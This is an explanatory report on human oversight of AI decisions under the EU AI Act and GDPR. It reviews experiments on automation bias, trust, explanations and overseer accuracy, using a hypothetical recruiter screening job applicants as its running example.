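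In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a program that predicted whether candidates would pass the US bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer. Its only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, though a program that predicted everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

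Eighty-three paid online crowd workers each judged eight candidates with the program's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and who had made the program. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of that, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was true, but none of it revealed the rule. Such material is called "trust junk."

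Two other experiments from 2026 used more helpful information. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 NASA scientists and engineers edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on plans for exploring Mars. For one draft, the participants used a chatbot that linked its answers to passages in the source papers, much as commercial products do. For the other, they used PaperTrail, which splits the chatbot's answers and the papers into separate claims, then marks which of the chatbot's claims lack support and which of the papers' claims it left out.

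*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 crowd workers eight claims to check, such as whether a windmill ever repays the energy used to build it. An AI judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Some participants also got a written explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest got neither. Everyone could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and had to choose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

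| Experiment | Information added | Stated trust | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | Accuracy figures, charts and similar candidates | Rose from 16.8 to 25.3 on a questionnaire | Participants followed the program in 82.6% of cases, against 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Support for each claim, instead of linked passages | Fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7 | Participants left slightly more of the draft unchanged (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means all of it), not a significant difference |
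| Warren and colleagues | A written explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty | No significant difference | Participants used the verdict in 58% or 52% of cases, against 54% without an explanation, not a significant difference |

Trust and reliance rose together in the first experiment, but in the second the NASA staff became warier of the AI and still kept just as much of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to effort, since participants had about 20 minutes per task and would have had to rework claims from long technical papers. The result matters for Article 14, under which overseers should stay aware of automation bias, because the caution these researchers expressed made no measurable difference to their behaviour.

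That result can be read in other ways. The team measured reliance by counting changed words, so a researcher who checked a sentence carefully and found it correct would look the same as one who never checked. Twenty-six people are also too few to rule out a modest effect. On the other hand, the team excluded 12 more participants, including some who rushed through without using the tools, and those may be the people who most resemble a busy employee.

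Warren and colleagues found that participants who trusted the AI more also followed it more, but the correlation was 0.43, so trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. A vendor that surveyed recruiters' trust would therefore learn little about how often they follow bad rankings. The same caution applies when patients say that labels make them trust a medical AI, as in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*.

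A provider could truthfully print the bar exam program's 93.7% accuracy figure in its instructions. Accuracy figures for particular groups would have exposed the problem, because the program predicted that every Black man would fail when only a fraction did, but Article 13 requires those figures only "when appropriate". Among participants who saw the least information, 12 of 28 mentioned problems with race or gender in the predictions. Fewer did so in the groups with more information, and nobody in any group fully worked out the rule. When asked about fairness, the groups differed significantly only on the question about race, not on those about gender, overall bias or ethics.

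Warren and colleagues' participants did much better. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, whichever explanation they got. Explanations reduced how much they read: 83% of people without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. Access to the documents seems to explain most of the participants' better performance. But the AI was wrong on half of the claims, which is far more often than anyone would tolerate in a product, and participants who chose to "do more research" didn't have to do it, as the recruiter would.

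Findings from medicine are similarly mixed. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations raised clinicians' stated trust in the AI's diagnoses by 17.5%. Clinicians gave higher trust scores when the AI agreed with their own diagnosis (7.6) than when it disagreed (4.8), so the scores probably partly reflected the comfort of agreement. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often raised trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

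The kind of explanation also affects how much people rely on a model. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, for instance that the applicant would have made the shortlist if their career gap had been six months. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on a model significantly more when such explanations gave a range of values, such as any gap under eight months, but not when they gave a single value. The effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants. More reliance is an improvement only where the model is right, but a vendor could easily advertise any increase in reliance as an improvement.

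### Warnings and stated doubt

A warning is the easiest way for a provider to tell overseers about automation bias. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, with help from an AI assistant that searched the web. In every assisted version, they warned workers that the evidence could mislead, and wherever they showed the assistant's rating, they said that it could be incorrect.

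The warnings did not prevent overreliance. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least certain, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict did worse than people without help when the verdict was wrong. The warnings may have reduced overreliance, but we can't tell because every assisted group received them.

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) varied what people learned about a system's limits. They gave 418 UK adults one of five introductions to an AI, then asked them to rate its assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. The introduction that revealed most about those limits included examples of a confident and an unconfident assessment, and explained that blurring or rotating a photograph slightly could change the AI's answer.

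Participants who got this introduction rated individual assessments differently from those who got the briefest one. The two groups' answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system no longer differed once the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's existing tendency to trust AI. The researchers did not measure reliance, because participants never had to make a diagnosis. Participants' ratings did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they did not learn which assessments had been correct.

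Ventura and colleagues may overstate their conclusion that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of images people got explained about 31% of the variation in how far their case ratings were from the AI's true performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. But true performance differed between the sets, so that distance would have varied even if everybody had given identical ratings. The two factors explained similar amounts of the variation in the ratings themselves, 6.4% and 5.4%.

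General warnings about a system apply equally to its right and wrong answers, so they don't show readers which ones to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a disclaimer persuades the reader to check 20. If she picks them at random, she will catch about two of the wrong ones. If the chatbot instead marks 20 answers as uncertain, including seven of the wrong ones, she will catch seven by checking those 20. The numbers are invented, but the advantage holds whenever the marked answers are more likely to be wrong than answers picked at random.

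Experiments with chatbots broadly support this. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an AI's wrong answers less often when it prefaced some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Martin-Boyle and colleagues, who reviewed similar work, report that a simple disclaimer that stays on the screen can also be effective. Marking doubtful words and withholding the direct answer, which are more intrusive, also reduced overreliance but often slowed people down. Neither method reliably improved appropriate reliance, which can happen when people reject good answers along with bad ones.

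Linking to sources has helped in some experiments, though perhaps not because people checked them. In one that Warren and colleagues describe, people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it listed sources, yet they opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers who ran it had also vetted the sources for quality, which no one does for an ordinary chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which citations raised trust even when they gave weak support.

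Users can also ignore an AI's stated uncertainty. The clinicians in the melanoma study gave an average trust score of 6.95 to the AI's high-confidence diagnoses and 6.96 to its low-confidence ones. Merely labelling advice as coming from AI does not seem to help either. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes one in which people followed an AI's advice to act dishonestly about as often whether or not they knew it came from an AI.

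### Designs that helped, and their price

Jain and colleagues got the best results from an assistant that did not give an opinion. They tested nine forms of help, each on a separate group of about 72 people, and compared them with a group that had no help. The table gives the share of correct judgements on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| Help on screen | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
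|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved people's performance when the assistant was right without harming it when the assistant was wrong. People who saw the full output did better still when the assistant was right, so showing the verdict could give a higher average with an assistant that is nearly always right. But people would then be least likely to catch its few errors, and catching errors is the reason for having an overseer.

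The benefit did not last. By a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped them significantly, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate. So a vendor that tests its interface on new recruiters could get a result that no longer holds a few months later.

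The team also tried having people judge only the sentences on which the AI was unsure, leaving the rest to the AI. When several people saw evidence and voted on each of those sentences, accuracy over the whole set reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This method requires several people to review every difficult case, which few employers would arrange for job applications.

Another approach is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced overreliance. In the study by Ewals and colleagues, every radiologist first assessed each scan alone. After seeing the program's output, the radiologists changed their advice on follow-up in 12 of 140 assessments. Seven changes corrected wrong advice, one made right advice wrong, and four left the advice wrong. The study had no group that saw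 the program's answer first, so it is unknown how much the order contributed.

Deciding first would take the recruiter most of the time the program was supposed to save. She could instead check only a sample of the files the program ranks low, but the choice of sample matters. In the earlier invented example, 20 of those files chosen at random would contain an average of 0.5 missed applicants, while the 20 or so with career gaps would contain three.

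Feedback on results also makes people more willing to use algorithms, Irlenbusch reports. In one forecasting experiment, people became less reluctant to use an algorithm as they learned how well it performed. In another experiment, managers who saw their own mistakes left more hiring decisions to an algorithm, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not make people more willing to accept it. Employers get little feedback of this kind outside experiments, since they almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

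### How far crowd workers stand in for recruiters

Most of the larger experiments used crowd workers, and Irlenbusch points out that laboratory and online studies are good at isolating a cause but often uncertain guides to behaviour elsewhere. The main problem in applying them to the AI Act is that participants receive the information whether they want it or not, so the experiments skip the step at which the Tanzanian clinic staff dropped out. Researchers also remove people who don't pay attention; Warren and colleagues, for example, excluded 22 participants who had failed more than one check. Removing them is sound for comparing explanations but probably overstates how carefully a workforce would read them.

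Crowd workers also have no manager waiting for a shortlist and nothing at stake if an applicant loses out. Some may not be doing the work themselves, which is why Ventura and colleagues included a question to detect people using generative AI. These differences make it hard to estimate the size of an effect in an office from these experiments, although its direction may well be the same.

Large samples of professionals are harder to recruit, as the samples of 20 radiologists and 26 NASA staff suggest, though the European Commission recruited one for an experiment on discriminatory AI advice. Professional knowledge might make up for poor documentation. The 2026 medical review found that more experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior ones, which is sensible, since they usually have less to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect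 ones, and they performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong.

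## Experiments on human overseers

Clinicians who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones can do harm by overruling a system as well as by following it. Article 14 is mostly about overriding wrong outputs, but overseers also have to leave correct ones alone.

### Overriding too little and too much

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer who catches half of the wrong decisions removes 50 errors. If she also overrides 10% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 90 errors. That leaves 140 errors, 40 more than if nobody had checked.

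She would break even if she wrongly overrode 50 of the 900, or about 5.6%. More generally:

break-even rate of false overrides = share of wrong outputs caught × (share of outputs wrong ÷ share of outputs right)

With a more accurate system, an overseer can make fewer false overrides before she increases the number of errors. If the system gets only 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong and she still catches half of those errors, six false overrides among the 990 correct decisions raise the total from 10 errors to 11.

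Psychologists analyse tasks like this with signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight. The theory separates how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones (sensitivity, written d′) from how much evidence she wants before she overrides anything (response bias, or the criterion c). Let H be the share of wrong outputs she overrides and F the share of correct ones. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. Then:

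d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means an overseer is guessing, and a higher c means she is more reluctant to override. For the overseer above, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28, so d′ is 1.28 and c is 0.64. The table compares her with invented colleagues on the same 1,000 decisions.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs caught, of 100 | Correct outputs overridden, of 900 | d′ | c | Errors left |
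|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | – | 100 |
| The overseer above | 50 | 90 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 140 |
| Equally sensitive, more reluctant | 14 | 8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 94 |
| Twice as sensitive, quick to override | 90 | 90 | 2.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Twice as sensitive, more reluctant | 65 | 13 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 48 |

The first overseer could reduce errors from 140 to 94 by overriding far less often. Nobody with her sensitivity can do noticeably better, and 94 errors is hardly an improvement on having no overseer. Only the last overseer helps much, and she needs both greater sensitivity and some restraint in overriding.

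A general warning about automation bias probably lowers c, the overseer's threshold for overriding the program. This helps only if overseers were too reluctant to override it before. To raise d′, their ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, overseers need information about the particular case, such as a fact about the applicant that the program didn't have.

Total accuracy does not show this difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 paper that applies the same theory, warns that an AI's recommendation can change how much evidence a person considers sufficient, and therefore which errors she makes. In the table, the total is 100 errors both with no overseer and with the quick overseer. With no overseer, all 100 are the AI's. The quick overseer leaves only ten of those but adds 90 of her own, which affect different people.

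Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. If a missed error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a false override, even the overseer who leaves 140 errors is worth having. That is plausible in hiring, where interviewing an unsuitable applicant wastes an hour but rejecting a suitable one may deprive her of the job. A recruiter who only overrides rejections can therefore make quite a few mistakes and still do more good than harm.

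### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested how people oversee hiring and lending decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, to simulate a job. To simulate a loan, each received 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which a pretend investment turned into 300, and then chose how much to give back to the lender.

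The researchers used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. The "generic" programs used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, sex and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" programs left out sex and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. Both figures are probably too high, because the team had no separate test data.

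In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose whom to hire or lend to. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. A group of 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 from a generic one. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate, and the fair group that it would not. Both of these groups also saw which characteristics their program favoured and a grade for each applicant on each characteristic.

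Participants followed the fair and generic programs at the same low rate. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either program, but they earned no more than people who had no program.

The advice still changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair program, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic program, the preference for women became a preference for men. The professionals' own stated preferences influenced their choices by the same amount in all three groups, so the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of their biases.

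Advice that people mostly disregarded could still reverse the result because the program leaned the same way in nearly all of the generic group's 5,724 choices. A small influence on each choice was enough. A recruiter who ignores the ranking half the time may still pass on its bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program even when it is more accurate, rather than automation bias. In signal detection terms, these overseers were very ready to override the advice but hardly sensitive to whether it was discriminatory. A plain warning about the generic program, of the kind a provider might put in its instructions for use, made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the program.

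Two features of the design make the result less damning than it looks. Participants earned money for picking good performers, so a biased program that predicted performance well gave them good advice for that purpose. They also saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic program used. Without a CV to read or anyone to call, they had little chance of noticing when a particular recommendation was wrong.

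Afterwards, 13 of the participants volunteered for one-hour interviews and small workshops in which they repeated some of the choices while thinking aloud. They said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They were happy to let AI analyse data, less happy to let it guide a decision, and least willing to let it judge the softer qualities that emerge in an interview. They complained that they never found out whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

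Thirteen volunteers can't represent 1,411 people, but their answers suggest why a legal power to override might go unused. The woman at number 130 would need a recruiter willing to disagree with the program and, if it reflected company policy, with the recruiter's own employer too.

The Commission drew much the same conclusion in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, published five months after the Act entered into force. The summary describes human oversight alone as not enough to prevent discrimination, and recommends combining it with fairer design, monitoring of results and changes in company culture.

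### Do people and AI do better together?

The Commission's participants did no better with AI than without it, which is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems covered, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as the recruiter does.

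They express the results as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not significant) |
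| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Whether the results in the first two rows are good news depends on what the employer would otherwise do. An employer that would otherwise use no AI can expect better decisions if it gives recruiters the program, but one that would otherwise let the program decide can expect worse decisions, on average, if it adds a recruiter. Lawmakers who require oversight are usually worried about the second kind of employer.

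The difference between decisions and creation matters because nearly all oversight consists of decisions, such as whether to accept or override an output, or whether to shortlist or reject a candidate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts a person can hand to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI both did the whole task and the person then chose between two answers. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. The creation result rests on just 34 measurements, although its difference from the decision result is statistically significant.

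Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much the relative skill of people and AI matters. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% were the same across tasks. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and reached 69% with the AI, still worse than the AI by itself. With bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and reached 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. That is a guess, but it fits the break-even rule, in which a low catch rate leaves hardly any room for false overrides.

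Results varied widely around the average from study to study, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. The experiments end in mid-2023, before most people had worked with capable language models.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, ran a test on 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. On the 952 questions used for the main results, the model GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, while majority answers from more than 420 crowd workers scored 49.9%. The researchers then tried sending questions to people whenever the model reported low confidence. The best version of this method scored 69.3%, 0.4 points higher than the model alone.

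People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored about 78%. Those questions were hard to identify because the model was nearly as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tests, its confidence was no help in predicting whether it was right.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain was not significant. People were mostly adopting the model's correct answers, although an overseer's purpose is to catch its errors.

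The participants were not experts, GPT-5-mini is a small model, and the study was much too small to confirm a gain of 0.4 points. Specialists might do considerably better on questions in their own field. In one test, on spotting manipulative behaviour in a conversation, lay people scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%. The lay people detected social manipulation while the model detected technical threats, so each could in principle catch what the other missed.

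Overseeing an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, is harder still. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one request after another until they stop reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue. Margaret Mitchell, who led the original proposal for model cards, and her co-authors now argue that long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony" that the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it fails. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents is early. They recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating staff, training people to recognise fatigue, and giving them work that maintains their own skills.

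### Green's case against relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that requirements for oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, policies and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green thinks all three approaches to human oversight fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one. Discretion helps only if officials use it well, and American judges who depart from risk scores often do so to detain people whom the score would have released. The third approach requires "meaningful" oversight, but none of the seven documents defined the term. Their common elements were that overseers should be able to override the system, understand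 it and weigh all the evidence. Green found little sign that the power to override or an understanding of the system improves decisions, or that people can reliably weigh all the evidence.

Green's second objection is that oversight makes a bad system easier to adopt. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. Green points out that this is circular. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply. He thinks a court that won't trust a score without a human check should doubt whether to allow the score at all.

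Oversight can also shift blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested a Black man based on a false face recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the software. Yet the chief himself had put the software's error rate at 96%, and police leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the detectives could have been more careful, but objects that they took the blame for their superiors' decision.

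In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) see the same thing in AI marketing, where the phrase "human in the loop" offers reassurance without evidence of what the human achieves. They suggest asking what effect the human has and who measured it.

Green's argument that overseers fail to catch errors is stronger than his argument that oversight legitimises bad systems. Researchers can measure whether overseers catch errors, but to show that oversight legitimises bad systems, they would have to know whether an agency would have given up the system if it could not have promised a human check. Green has telling examples of this but no count, and some agencies would presumably have bought the system anyway and used it with no check at all. His proposed standard doesn't depend on the answer, though. He wants agencies to improve or abandon an algorithm that needs frequent correction,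 not to remove the human overseers.

### Where overseers have succeeded

Overseers do sometimes catch errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program that scores calls about possible child neglect to help staff decide which to investigate. Green cites a 2020 evaluation by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff overrode many of the program's mistaken scores, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, gives two other examples: drivers who took control of self-driving cars in time, and the millions of people who have spotted false statements by chatbots.

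These people all had information besides the machine's output. The Allegheny staff knew what the caller had alleged, the driver could see the road, and a chatbot's user may already know the subject. The Commission's professionals and the people judging hotel reviews had only the information the AI had. These few cases are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the recruiter will do more good by reading file 130, or phoning the applicant to ask about the career gap, than by viewing the ranking more sceptically.

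Expertise alone may not be enough for overseers to catch an AI's mistakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were.

EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines a dozen common assumptions about oversight and gives a case in which each one failed. In one case, Polish job centres used a program between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy caseloads, little training and no clear rules on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

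The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz, Baum and colleagues' interdisciplinary study *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Overseers need a means to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds organisational measures, including decent working conditions and enough time for each review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes two of the four conditions more concrete. Training should include cases that the trainer knows the system got wrong, and overriding the system should not harm the careers of staff whose managers measure how many cases they process.

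These conditions are expensive to meet, and Green notes that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The EDPS also rejects the idea that a careful overseer makes a poor system acceptable, and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the process as fully automated.

Some errors show up only across many cases. A recruiter reading one application can't see that a screening program has ranked people with career gaps low all year. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends several layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns across weeks of outputs and can have the system retrained, and a third enforces legal duties. The second person would find the career-gap problem and help later applicants, but earlier applicants might well have been rejected by then.

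Even an overseer who catches few errors may be wanted for other reasons. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that a human decision-maker can be answerable in a way that software can't, and can respond to someone's circumstances. Their example is a teacher who finds out why a pupil is doing badly before grading her. A recruiter could similarly learn that an applicant took a career break to care for a sick parent. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports these aims, since it has no rules on how long oversight should last and too few on how organisations should arrange it. Both aims assume that the overseer talks to the person concerned, or at least reads their file.

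### Automation bias in the AI Act

Automation bias is the only psychological bias named in the AI Act, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention one explicitly. They found little in the drafting history to explain the choice. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, although that is what the Commission's own researchers reported.

Laux and Ruschemeier object to the EU AI Act's focus on providers because research links automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, screen design and whether people have to answer for their results. Providers control little of this beyond the screen design. The two researchers think courts could read the employer's duty to appoint competent, trained and supported overseers as including a duty to help those overseers stay aware of the bias.

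Laux and Ruschemeier also reject the idea that a provider could satisfy Article 14 with a notice. The article requires oversight to be effective, and a provider can't know whether it is without finding out whether the notice made anyone more aware. A cautious provider might go too far the other way and design a product that encourages people to override, which would lower c without raising d′ in the earlier table's terms. The provider would look compliant, but the false overrides would harm the employer and some of the applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier allow that legislators may have preferred human errors to machine errors in order to keep people in charge.

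Proving a violation would be hard. A recruiter who accepts one wrong ranking may have been biased or may simply have made a mistake, and it takes many decisions to tell which. Re-enacting those decisions in an experiment would be slow and costly. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is more practical to have an expert witness examine how the company organised the work, for example by checking time stamps for signs that nobody was paying attention. A record of 200 approvals in ten minutes would be an obvious sign. But hiring software is not required to log overrides, so the expert may have little evidence to examine.

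Often nobody can say what the right decision was. In one example, ten men and ten women apply, and the program recommends four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's own fairness minimum of 80%. The overseer might still reasonably judge the result fair, since one more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on numerical thresholds. If she did, it would be difficult to show that automation bias had caused her to make a mistake.

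### Testing oversight before it counts

Several researchers have concluded that a company should have to show that its human overseers are effective. The Parliament Magazine article proposed making randomised trials part of the assessment that high-risk systems undergo before sale. If people could not correct a system's biases in the trial, the company would not be allowed to use it in that form. Legislators did not adopt the proposal. The article also reported an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard a poor algorithm, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

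Green proposes that government agencies run experiments in stages, first with members of the public, because that is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. Agencies would have to publish the evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body, as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already must for surveillance technology. After adopting a system, agencies would keep tracking overrides, including whether officials override it more often for one race than another.

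Compliance with human oversight rules is more likely to be checked with a checklist than with experiments. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can quickly tick these off without learning whether the overseer has ever stopped anything. Langer and colleagues worry that without testable standards almost any arrangement could pass, since a company can justify it afterwards as the best available. But they accept that experiments need expertise that small firms lack, and that results from one workplace may not carry over to another. They suggest using experiments where a checklist gives no clear answer. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight scheme a possible "gold standard" but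 doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies have much interest in it. Failing that, they want technical standards to require companies to keep up with research on how people work with AI.

Such an experiment may take less work than it seems. Suppose a vendor asks 50 recruiters to review 40 ranked applications each and plants ten wrong rankings in every set. At five minutes a file, the reviews would take about 167 hours. The recruiters would have 500 chances to catch an error and 1,500 chances to wrongly change a correct ranking. That is enough to measure the share of errors they catch to within about four percentage points and the share of correct rankings they spoil to within about one. The margins would be slightly wider in practice because answers from the same recruiter will resemble one another.

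Suppose the recruiters catch half of the program's errors and wrongly override 3% of its correct rankings. If the program gets 10% of rankings wrong in ordinary use, the recruiters cut the errors in 1,000 rankings from 100 to 77, and oversight passes. If the program gets only 1% wrong, they raise the errors from 10 to about 35, and oversight fails. A regulator could therefore approve a team of overseers only for a particular system, and a large enough update to that system would require a new test.

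Overseers would probably do better on such a test than in ordinary work. People who know they are being tested tend to be more attentive, and errors are easier to find when a quarter of the files contain one than when one in a hundred does. The vendor could correct for this after the sale by slipping a few test files into ordinary work, with the employer's agreement.

Choosing the planted errors is harder, because the vendor needs cases with an indisputable right answer. It could use files that the program had misread, for instance by missing a degree, or pairs of applications that are identical except for a career gap in one, so that any difference in rank must be a mistake. Even if recruiters caught both kinds of error, this would show little about how well they judge between different applicants who are roughly equally good, as many of their decisions require.

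## Explanations and appeals for people affected by a decision

The person most likely to notice a mistake may be the one it harms. The woman at number 130 knows what she did during the gap in her work history. The program lacks this information, as does a recruiter who never opens her file. EU law gives her some ways to find out how the program assessed her and, in certain cases, to contest the result. Most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and one comes from the AI Act.

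### Rights under the GDPR

Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation whether it is processing their personal data and get a copy of it. If the organisation made an automated decision, it must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

Article 22 is stronger but covers fewer decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene,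 give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green pointed out. If a recruiter clicks "approve" on the program's 160 rejections, her employer can say that a person made the decisions, and the applicants lose the right to contest them.

Courts have begun to examine what human reviewers contribute to automated decisions. Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed for suspected fraud went to court in Amsterdam to find out why. The lower court accepted Uber's argument that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the appeal court found that this review was little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain its decisions.

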